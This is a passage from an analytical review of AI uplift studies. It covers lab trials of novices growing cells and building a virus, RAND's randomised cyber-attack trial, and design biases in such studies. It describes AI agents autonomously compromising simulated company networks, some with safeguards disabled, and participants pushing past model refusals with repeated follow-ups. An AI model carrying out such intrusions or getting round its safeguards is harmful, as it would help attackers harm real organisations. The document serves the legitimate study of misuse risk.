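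The tasks were separate, although the phrase "core sequence" suggests a chain. The staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not use the DNA they had assembled. This made the trial safer, and it let people attempt the virus task even if their own DNA was faulty, as the Los Alamos team recommends. But in a real project, faulty DNA would spoil the later stages, and a beginner might spend weeks looking for the cause in the wrong place. Tracing a failure back through several stages could be where AI helps most or where its mistakes do the most damage, but the trial can't show which.

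The choice of virus also simplified the task. Active Site notes that this virus is generally considered easier to build than influenza. The completion rates for the core sequence therefore probably overstate how many participants could have built something dangerous in the same eight weeks, with or without AI.

Other features of the trial made success less likely than it might be for a determined attacker. Anyone who would have finished in the twelfth week counted as a failure, and participants were not allowed to study at home. The order of the tasks also used up time, because participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus, and the RNA task only became available in session 23, with 17 sessions left. Active Site says it deliberately made the conditions very challenging.

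These features bias the results in opposite directions, so neither 5.2% nor 6.6% can be read as a real attacker's chance of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk. Its participants used ordinary chatbots, while someone else might connect a model to specialised biology software. Righetti adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

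### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Beginners' lack of hands-on skill is the natural explanation for why models that outscore virologists fail to help them in a laboratory. Some of the trial's evidence supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people need to see a technique done. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Using AI more also did not predict success at growing cells, but this is weak evidence because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

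The results for the separate tasks fit the explanation badly. Growing cells is the standard example of a task that requires tacit knowledge, yet 55.3% of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, although their own planning figure was 53%. The bigger surprise was that the AI group led by 13.6 percentage points at growing cells and had no lead at assembling DNA. The researchers had expected the largest gain at assembling DNA, which involves much more analysis on a screen, and a gain of only 5 points at growing cells. If poor manual skill had been the whole problem, AI should have helped least with growing cells.

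The participants' conversations with the models suggest another explanation. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for the DNA task. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to request the right ones.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) report a fuller analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right. Across the models they compared, advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026.

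How long the null result holds for later models depends on why participants failed. If they couldn't learn manual skills from text, a model with better knowledge of biology would make little difference, and the result might hold for years. If the advice was wrong, the result could be out of date as soon as the advice improves. Evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this may already have happened for part of the work since the trial ended in August 2025.

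In the trial, 18.2% of the AI group produced the virus, so better advice about DNA could have raised that group's completion rate from 5.2% to roughly 18.2% at most, unless it also helped with the virus task. That maximum would have been nearly three times the internet group's rate.

Wrong advice in a transcript doesn't prove that the participant followed it, or would have succeeded with the right advice. The effects of skill and advice are also hard to separate, because an experienced biologist would have noticed many of the mistakes and asked again. Hong and colleagues raise the possibility of poor elicitation, meaning that participants failed to get the best help the models could give. The text exchanged between a participant and the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the trial, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of sickly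 cells might have made a problem easier to diagnose than a beginner's description would.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations without another trial by having an expert rephrase a sample of the participants' questions and put them to the same mid-2025 models. If the answers were still wrong, the models lacked the information. Otherwise, the participants needed to ask better questions, and a longer course on using AI might have helped them.

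### A repeat with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. Such a trial would be a good test of whether bad advice or manual skill was the main obstacle. If it was bad advice, the AI group should improve most at assembling DNA. If the models give correct advice and beginners still fail at that task as often as before, manual skill becomes the better explanation, and the 2025 result deserves more weight than the transcripts suggest.

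In his METR post, Righetti proposes running trials like this about every six months and using them to check the cheaper question-based tests that developers run on each new model. Four new frontier models came out during his trial, so he doesn't expect a trial for every release. He accepts that the plan only works if the developer can tighten safeguards after release. That excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the weights.

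The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, one of the question sets in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money. He also says that most of the costs are fixed and that letting participants use an additional model is straightforward. That is true if everyone in the AI group may use all the models, as they could in 2025. But testing whether a new model helps more than an old one requires a separate group for each, and with completion rates this low the groups would have to be large.

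The 2025 trial makes the next one easier to design because researchers now have a realistic figure for how many beginners succeed without AI. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. A repeat with the same number of participants would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise that large from the internet group's 6.6% success rate, but it would probably miss a doubling of that rate.

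## Simulated computer attacks as a proxy

Participants in a cybersecurity study can carry out a real attack on a practice network, whereas those in a biology study can't make a dangerous virus, so researchers give them a harmless one. The commands that take over a computer on the practice network would also take over an identical computer in a hospital, where using them would be a crime because the hospital hasn't agreed to it. The proxy task can therefore include the act that written plans and laboratory exercises leave out.

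Practice networks are also convenient to study. A participant loses minutes when an attempt fails, but can lose a week when a dish of cells dies. Software can log every command, so researchers can see where people got stuck. Scoring is simple in capture-the-flag challenges, where the designers hide a short piece of text, the flag, that participants can reach only by solving the problem.

### What a practice network leaves out

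The designers of a practice network usually plant a flaw in it, and the participants know that a way in exists. Real attackers don't know whether one exists and have to decide when to give up. An AI system that keeps suggesting things to try is therefore more useful in the exercise than in a real attack, where there may be no way in.

Most practice networks also have nobody defending them. A participant can make a hundred clumsy attempts unnoticed, but a hospital's security staff might respond to the third. A study without defenders will overstate AI's value if AI encourages people to try many things quickly, and will miss a benefit if AI helps them avoid detection. Participants also lose nothing if they fail, while a criminal might go to prison.

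Some exercises guide participants with a series of questions. A question such as "Which program on this server is out of date?" reveals that the server matters and that its weakness is old software, both of which an attacker would have to discover. Researchers can avoid giving this help by setting an objective without directions, as in a practice-network study by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. The team used logs of participants' activity to infer what they were trying to do.

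AISI has gone further with Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers planted no route to the objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models working alone, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved the objective in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models were given only the objective.

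Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real networks contain mistakes too, so this one may have made the test more realistic as well as easier.

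### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants had AI and the rest did not. Their skill tiers ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

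The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. Participants had eight hours. The AI models, which participants used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured whether participants completed each chain, how far they got, and how long they took.

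| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The estimates for completing whole chains were mostly not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates is around 20 percentage points. An 18-point gain is therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of nearly 40 points.

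Aguirre and colleagues say the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps less skilled people most and so narrows the skill gap. They call the evidence for this limited. The two gains differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be nearly 30 points if the tiers were equal in size. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could finish the easiest chain without AI.

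The harder chains produced the same floor effect as the Active Site trial, so they provide little evidence about uplift. They do show that the chatbots of 2025 couldn't get most of these participants through a difficult attack in eight hours.

### Getting started or getting through

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which improves performance on every task. The distinction matters for policy because help with getting started could create new attackers, while help with execution would make existing ones more successful. Two of the report's recommendations reflect the first possibility: AI developers should avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and companies should prepare for more persistent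 ones.

The question format could produce the same pattern even if AI helped equally throughout. Participants who get stuck early may never reach the later questions, so the people who do reach them are a selected group, and AI changes who is in it. Here is an invented example with 100 novices in each group, of whom 40 are able and 60 are less able:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the first question | 40 able | 40 able and 30 less able |
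| Chance of answering the second, if able | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of answering the second, if less able | 10% | 20% |
| Answer the second question | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate among those who reached it | 50% | 43% |

AI raises everyone's chance on the second question by 10 percentage points, yet the success rate among those who reach it falls from 50% to 43%. A researcher who looked only at this group would conclude that AI helps people with the first question but hinders them on the second. Comparing everyone who began avoids this error, but it still shows a gain of 30 points on the first question and only 10 on the second, partly because 30 of the 100 people with AI never reached the second.

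If the opening question is easy to paste into a chatbot, a correct answer may reflect the chatbot's knowledge and be only weak evidence that the person has learned to begin an attack. But the control group can also see from a series of questions what to work on next. An attacker without AI would have to work that out alone, so the format could hide some of the help that AI gives with getting started.

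A different trial could separate the two kinds of uplift. Researchers could give everyone the answer to the first question and then randomly assign AI access for the rest, which would measure help with execution among comparable people. They could also let one group use AI for the first question only. If that group still did better on later questions than people who never had AI, the early help would have given them lasting skills or motivation.

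### Why finishers' times mislead

The speed figures have a related problem because they cover only people who finished. Suppose that ten of 40 novices finish without AI, in four hours on average. AI halves the time each of those ten needs, so they average two hours, and it allows seven others to finish in six hours each. Finishers with AI then take about 3.6 hours on average, so AI seems to make people only 1.1 times as fast, although it doubled the speed of everyone who would have finished without it.

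The error can also go the other way. If AI doesn't speed up the original ten but lets ten others finish in one hour each, the average falls to 2.5 hours. AI then appears to make people 1.6 times as fast, even though the original ten took as long as before. The figure of 2.2 for RAND's novices could therefore be too high or too low, apart from its statistical uncertainty. A better measure is the share of the whole group that has finished by each hour, with everyone who fails counted as unfinished when time runs out.

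*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) used a similar method in an early human study of Meta's Llama 3 405B. The 62 volunteers were all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each volunteer spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine and then an hour on another with Llama 3. Novices completed 39 phases in total with the model and 32 without it, or about one extra phase for every four or five people. Experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice completed a whole challenge.

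The hour with AI always came second, so practice could have improved its results and tiredness could have worsened them. The comparison of phases also had the selection problem described above, because the clock for each phase started only when a participant had finished the previous one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't allow sound conclusions about whether the model caused the differences. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a later experiment on repairing flawed software, balanced its tasks better by giving each participant two with AI and two without, and by using every task in both conditions across the group.

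### Refusals and the attacker they represent

Half of RAND's participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient.

Refusals probably affect beginners most. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people who used an AI assistant during a live hacking contest. About half had little or no experience of using AI for security problems, but 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in novices' conversations. If RAND's novices had the same difficulty, safeguards may have reduced the advantage they got from AI.

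RAND's trial therefore represents an attacker who uses ordinary commercial chatbots and has no special skill at getting past refusals. That is a sensible threat model for measuring how much those products add to the risk when their safeguards work. The trial doesn't represent a gang that downloads a model and removes its safeguards, and it can't show how much a commercial model would help if its safeguards failed.

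Safeguards can also change during a trial that lasts several months. Paskov and colleagues list changing safety filters among the reasons participants may not all receive the same treatment. Researchers could record refusals by date and add a group that uses the same models with safeguards off. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with safeguards disabled, so a government-backed trial might be able to arrange such access.

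### When the model carries out the attack

Participants with AI in the RAND trial got advice from a chatbot but still had to operate the practice computers themselves. An AI agent can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. This raises the question of how much a person adds to such a system, and whether a novice mostly slows it down.

Tang and colleagues' contest suggests that novices often slow the AI down. People commonly pasted in a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They typically ran the AI's suggested commands and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reviewing them. They were slowly relaying commands and output between the model and the computer. Agents using the same family of models didn't need a person to do this, and the best of 12 combinations of agent and model would have come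 second in the contest, at a cost of under $100.

The best of 12 overstates typical performance, and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the human teams' difficulty to weak prompting, because participants with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. But they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so the participants rated as more expert may have done better because they knew more about security.

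Another contest had a similar result, but with even less control over who used AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes an event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have been more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty tasks, at 3.89 times. It also warns that AI can raise beginners' apparent output without giving them real skill. This is a good reason for an employer to worry, but a criminal may not care about lacking the skill if AI provides the output they need.

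Another RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), most directly calls the RAND trial into question. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, using its Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only a little, to deal with unresponsive processes.

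The trial's null result therefore went out of date within months as a guide to who can complete these challenges, though it remains evidence about 2025 chatbots. The follow-up can't show whether the improvement came from better models or from letting them act, because both changed at once. Its times and costs may be slightly too low, because one model used progress that a different model had left on a target.

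Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do these tasks. That is plausible, but the people who ran the agent were researchers who knew the challenges and could recognise when a process had stopped. A small, inexpensive trial in which novices install and run the agent themselves would test the claim. If most of them succeeded, there would be little reason to run another large trial of chatbot advice on the same challenges.

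Agents have also completed longer exercises. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The hospital gang from the earlier example has a few thousand dollars to spend, enough for a dozen such runs if it had the model without its safeguards.

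Evidence from real misuse is consistent with this shift. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), the share of these users whom Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Anthropic says AI can now do work inside a compromised network for less sophisticated attackers who once lacked the knowledge to do it. The percentages may not describe attackers in general, because they cover only users whom Anthropic had caught and could study in detail, and improved detection could account for some of the rise.

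A novice with a chatbot is therefore now a poor model of an attacker for the technical part of an intrusion. Someone still has to choose a victim, obtain and set up the agent, notice when it is going wrong, and turn access into money. Human skill can also complement an agent's. In Tang and colleagues' contest, people solved a larger share of the reverse-engineering challenges, which require working out how a finished program works. AISI likewise notes that a person steering the agent could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

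Irregular's *Offense at Scale* warns against treating full autonomy as the only sign of danger. AI can also increase the danger by making the hardest parts of an attack easy enough to repeat against many targets. An expert who still makes every important decision but can attack twenty companies in the time one used to take is much more dangerous, even though a study of a single network would record the same success rate as before.

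A trial suited to current systems would compare people without AI, people using a chatbot, people using an agent, and, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, an agent working alone. It would give participants several targets and count how many they compromised in a fixed time. The objective would be to enter a network and then do whatever the attacker in the threat model wanted to do there.

Such a trial would also need active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues argue, and some of them should have AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that people working with a language model raised fewer false alarms when identifying deceptive emails and missed fewer intrusions. If AI helps both sides, testing attackers against an undefended network will overstate how much it helps them in practice. Adding defenders makes the experiment harder to run, because the results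 also depend on the defenders' skill and alertness. Researchers would have to assign defenders to attackers at random and conceal which attackers had AI.

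## Participants and study rules in place of real attackers

Even on a realistic network with alert defenders, the attackers would be volunteers who had signed a consent form and agreed to follow rules. Changing the participants or the rules can change how much AI seems to help, just as changing the task can. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, and asked people who had run uplift studies what problems they had met. The resulting list is useful, but it mostly leaves open whether each problem raises or lowers the measured uplift.

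### Motive, patience and fear

Participants who answer an advertisement may be less motivated than an attacker, who has chosen the project and may care about little else. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions.

Weak motivation lowers success both with and without AI. On a hard task this usually shrinks the difference between the two groups, because people who give up in the second week fail either way. But the ratio of the groups' success rates could rise. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped novices in the RAND cyber trial partly by motivating them to continue. A fanatic doesn't need that encouragement, so a study of half-hearted participants may overstate how much AI multiplies a fanatic's chances of success.

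The Active Site trial provides a little evidence on both points. Attendance was similar with and without AI, as 13 of the 77 people with AI and 12 of the 76 without it fell short of the requirement. Among the 128 who met it, the success rate at growing cells was 17 percentage points higher in the AI group, compared with 14 points higher among all participants. The ratio of the two groups' success rates barely changed (1.28 instead of 1.25). That fits the idea that persistence raises success in both groups, but a change of three points could easily be chance.

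To bring participants' motivation closer to an attacker's, McCaslin and colleagues suggest an hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones, but they warn that bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* avoided that problem by offering no reward for good answers. Most participants in its written tasks were staff paid by the hour, who had little to gain from breaking the rules. Bonuses seem better suited to a supervised laboratory, where researchers control the devices, and pay without bonuses to a study where people use their own computers.

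Participants also have nothing to fear from asking an AI system about dangerous subjects. An attacker using a commercial service might ask fewer or vaguer questions, because the company keeps a record and may ban the account or call the police. Studies therefore probably overstate how much help a cautious attacker would get from such a service, though not from a model running on the attacker's own computer. None of the trials described so far measured this effect. Researchers could test it by telling some participants that a suspicious question would end their session.

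### Employees and colleagues

Researchers sometimes recruit from their own organisation because it is quick, or recruit only people with security clearance because the material is sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues point out that an AI company's employees may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with clearance may know far more about the subject.

Skilled participants can bias a result in either direction. They know how to get good answers from a model, which would exaggerate the help an ordinary criminal would get. But they also succeed more often without AI, which leaves less room for improvement. In the RAND cyber trial, technical participants gained less than novices on the easiest attack chain, which is weak evidence for the second effect. In the Active Site trial, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test tended to do better at growing cells, by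 a similar amount in both groups. On an easy task, clever employees will probably make AI look less useful than it would be to the attacker. But if nearly everyone fails a task, such employees may be the only people who succeed often enough for researchers to detect any effect.

Colleagues may also help one another. If someone with AI shares the AI's answers with the control group, that group benefits from AI too, and the measured uplift falls. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* kept its ten participants apart for the whole task, and Hong et al. put their two groups in separate spaces.

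Putting the groups in separate spaces creates a different problem. McCaslin and colleagues describe how one participant's mistake with shared laboratory equipment can spoil the samples of everyone who uses it afterwards. If only the AI group uses that equipment, the mistake lowers only that group's success, and the drop looks like an effect of AI. Researchers could have the groups swap rooms halfway through, so that both run the same risk.

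*Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising at the level where people influence one another, for instance by assigning whole offices to one group or the other. This keeps tips shared between colleagues within the same group, but it reduces statistical power because people in the same office tend to get similar results. With 20 offices of ten people and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' results, 200 participants provide about as much information as 105 assigned individually.

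### Skill with AI, now and later

How much an AI system helps depends on how well its user can use it. Expert L, whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. The gap between what models can do and what users get from them can be large. On the question sets in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the best models working alone often beat novices who had access to several of them.

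Training can narrow the gap. Most practitioners McCaslin and colleagues consulted thought that participants should have AI training or experience when a study is meant to find the most a model can do. If only the AI group receives training, however, its members may learn some biology from it, and the training's effect would then look like the model's. Hong and colleagues avoided this by training all participants before assigning them to groups, using generic examples that did not come from the study's tasks.

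The trial's four-hour course can't have made anyone an expert user. The trial found no clear sign that participants with more previous AI experience gained more from AI at growing cells (p = 0.12), but a trial of this size would detect only a very large difference, so the question remains open. Some participants instead rely on AI too much. McCaslin and colleagues mention people who have both AI and the internet but forget about the internet.

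Random assignment also gives AI to people who don't want it. Some members of the AI group in the Active Site study hardly used the models, but their results still count towards the group's average. The study therefore measures the effect of offering people access. An attacker who seeks out AI will probably use it more, so the effect on them could be larger.

Expert A complained that researchers often conflate how well people use AI for a task "right now" with how well they would use the same model after several more years of learning to use such systems. Trials with ordinary users measure the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know the second. The second matters more for a model that users can download, because the company can't withdraw it before they have had years of practice, as it could with a model that runs on its own servers.

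A third group would help to separate the two. Its participants would also have AI, but each would work with someone who is very good at using AI and knows nothing about the subject. The gap between this group and the ordinary AI users would be a rough estimate of how much practice could add. That estimate might still be too low, because today's best users may be worse than the average user in five years.

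Practice may also matter less than it seems. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested on the RAND challenges needed only simple instructions, so within months better software had removed much of the need for a skilled user. A forecast that allowed for users' improvement but kept the 2025 chatbots fixed would have missed this.

The alternatives that a new model is compared against also improve over time, so its measured uplift could stay small even as the people using it become far more dangerous. Expert D called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers should therefore always report the AI group's success rate alongside the difference or ratio between groups.

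### What the control group may use

The Active Site trial's ban on asking other people for advice applied to both groups, so it did not favour either directly. It could still change the measured uplift, because human advice can either replace an AI system's help or make it more valuable. Here are some invented success rates:

| | No human advice | Human advice allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 20% |
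| With AI, if people mostly repeat what it says | 20% | 22% |
| With AI, if people catch its mistakes | 20% | 40% |

A study that bans human advice would find an uplift of 10 percentage points. For an attacker who can ask people, the true uplift would be 2 points if those people mostly repeat what the AI says and 20 points if they catch its mistakes. None of the trials described so far varied human advice, so there is no direct evidence on which is more common, though it probably depends on the task. The models in the Active Site trial often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and an experienced forum member might have noticed. The ban may have made the trial understate AI's value on that task and overstate it on tasks where the models were usually right.

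Critics of such bans propose giving both groups every tool a real attacker would have, including forums and messaging, and withholding only the AI from one group. The difference in results would still measure AI's contribution, because the groups would differ only in AI access. It would also be the figure that matters for risk, because real attackers aren't bound by a trial's rules.

The proposal is right in principle but hard to carry out. A stranger on a forum may paste a participant's question into a chatbot and send back its answer, which would give the control group access to AI. Results would also depend partly on who happened to reply, so the study would need more participants. Attackers also have good reasons not to ask strangers openly. As a workable compromise, researchers could hire a few advisers who don't use AI and don't know which group a question comes from, and allow every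 participant the same number of questions. The Los Alamos pilot, where staff helped anyone who got stuck, had no such limit.

An internet without AI is also becoming an unrealistic test condition. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines, and the Scale AI and SecureBio researchers had control participants use a search tab without them. McCaslin and colleagues add that people increasingly publish text written by AI, which blocking chatbots won't remove. A filtered internet is a suitable baseline for a policy that compares a model with the tools of a few years ago, but it will usually overstate what a new model adds to the tools people have now.

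### When the control group uses AI anyway

Contamination occurs when control participants use AI against the rules. Expert A expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot.

The bias is easy to calculate. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, and that a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully. The control group's success rate becomes:

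0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The measured difference falls from 20 percentage points to 16, and the ratio from 3.0 to 2.1. If researchers know how many people cheated, they can recover the original difference by dividing 16 by 0.8, the share who kept to the rules. This correction assumes that the cheaters would have gained as much as everyone else, which may be wrong if people cheat because they are struggling.

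To find out how many participants cheated, researchers can monitor devices or, as practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues, let people admit it without penalty after the study. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding these four did not change any of the conclusions.

Others may have cheated without admitting it, but contamination is a poor explanation for that trial's null result. If AI raised completion of the core sequence by the 15 percentage points forecasters expected, more than half of the control group would have had to cheat and get AI's full benefit to shrink the measured gain to 7 points. Seven points is about the top of the trial's confidence interval.

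### The attacker behind each rule

The Active Site trial's eight weeks of half-day sessions represent someone with a part-time project and a firm deadline. A deadline can bias the result either way. Suppose most people would finish in the seventh week with AI and in the tenth without it. A trial that stopped after eight weeks would show a large gain in the success rate, but one that stopped after six or twelve would show almost none. AI users in the Active Site trial did succeed at growing cells sooner, so the cutoff date can affect the result.

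The ban on studying at home makes participants represent attackers who set the project aside when they leave the laboratory, which a committed attacker is unlikely to do. Researchers imposed the ban because they can't see what control participants do at home. It probably lowered success in both groups, but its effect on uplift is uncertain. Studying at home might help more with an AI tutor than with a textbook, but people without AI have more reading to catch up on. Having participants work alone represents a lone attacker and will usually overstate what AI adds for a team.

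The Active Site trial switched off safety classifiers, so its participants represent people who can get past them. They also give an early view of people using downloadable models, which tend to catch up with the leading commercial models some time later. The trial will overstate uplift for ordinary subscribers on any task that the classifiers would have blocked. The RAND cyber trial left safeguards on, so it may understate uplift for anyone with an unrestricted model.

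Models can also change while a study is running. Active Site's AI group had access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. A group whose models change represents a subscriber who can switch to each new release, while a fixed version represents someone who has downloaded a model and kept it. The comparison with the control group remained fair because everyone in the AI group got the new models on the same day. But the trial mostly measured the models of June 2025, and it probably understates how much GPT-5 would have helped if it had been available from the start. Claude Opus 4 also came out halfway through the Scale AI and SecureBio study, but only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

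Unannounced changes to a model are worse than announced ones because early and late participants may get different treatments without the researchers knowing. While Expert N's team was designing a cyber study, a model that had been willing to help began to refuse much more often under the same name. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version. When the provider won't allow that, researchers can assign equal numbers of people to both groups every week and ask the model the same test questions each day to detect changes.

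### Knowing who has AI

Participants in an uplift study always know whether they have AI, unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, who don't know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. This knowledge may change how they work. People with AI may persist because they expect to succeed, or stop thinking because they expect the model to solve the problem. People without it may give up because they feel disadvantaged, or try harder to prove they can manage. Measured uplift could therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to predict which.

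Control participants in the Active Site trial might well have become discouraged, because they took a course on using AI, were then denied access to it, and grew more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped. But both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, and about the same number dropped out of each. Although effort and frustration were self-reported, these results suggest that disappointment did not distort the comparison much.

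Paskov and colleagues say that researchers must decide whether to treat participants' expectations as a source of error or as part of how people really use AI. The answer should differ between the groups. A real attacker with AI knows they have it, so any confidence it gives them is part of the risk. The control group's disappointment at not getting AI comes only from the study, because real attackers who lack AI did not lose it through random assignment.

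The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers note that no placebo for a language model exists. An older chatbot comes closest. If both groups have a chatbot and neither knows which version, their expectations should be similar, although the study then measures what the new model adds to the old one. To measure the effect of expectation alone, researchers could also give two groups the same model and tell only one of them that it is the most advanced available.

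### Likely errors and remedies

Researchers can't add up these errors to correct a result, because almost none of them has a measured size. They can state which ones apply to the attacker in their threat model and focus on those. The directions below show whether each error makes measured uplift higher or lower than the true uplift for that attacker.

| Substitution | Likely error | Possible remedy |
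|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers for determined attackers | Difference too low on hard tasks; ratio possibly too high | Bonuses for milestones, on supervised devices |
| People with no fear of detection | Too high for commercial services | Penalties for suspicious questions |
| Skilled employees for ordinary criminals | Too low on easy tasks; too high if they use AI unusually well | Outside recruits, with skills tested beforehand |
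| Colleagues who share tips | Too low | Separate groups, or whole offices assigned together |
| Today's AI users for practised ones | Too low for later years | A third group with expert AI users beside them |
| No human advice | Too high if advice would replace AI's help; too low if it would catch AI's mistakes | The same realistic tools or advisers for both groups |
| Control participants who secretly use AI | Too low | Monitoring, an amnesty and a statistical correction |
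| A short deadline | Too high if AI mainly saves time; too low if nobody finishes | A longer trial that records when each person finishes |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Too high for ordinary subscribers | Separate groups with classifiers on and off |
| New models during the study | Too low for the newest model | A fixed version, or results reported by date |
| Participants who know their group | Uncertain | An older chatbot for the control group |

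## Testing whether a proxy predicts real performance

Even with ideal participants and realistic rules, a study would measure performance on a proxy task, and researchers can't check that performance against real attacks. The available evidence on whether proxies predict real performance comes from fields where researchers can observe the real outcome, and from comparisons of one safe task with another.

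### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. It can take years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a perfect surrogate would require. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it also has to satisfy:

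P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the true outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a surrogate that failed to predict the real outcome. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats, hoping to save lives. Researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate despite suppressing irregular beats, because they also affected the heart in ways that the count of those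 beats did not capture.

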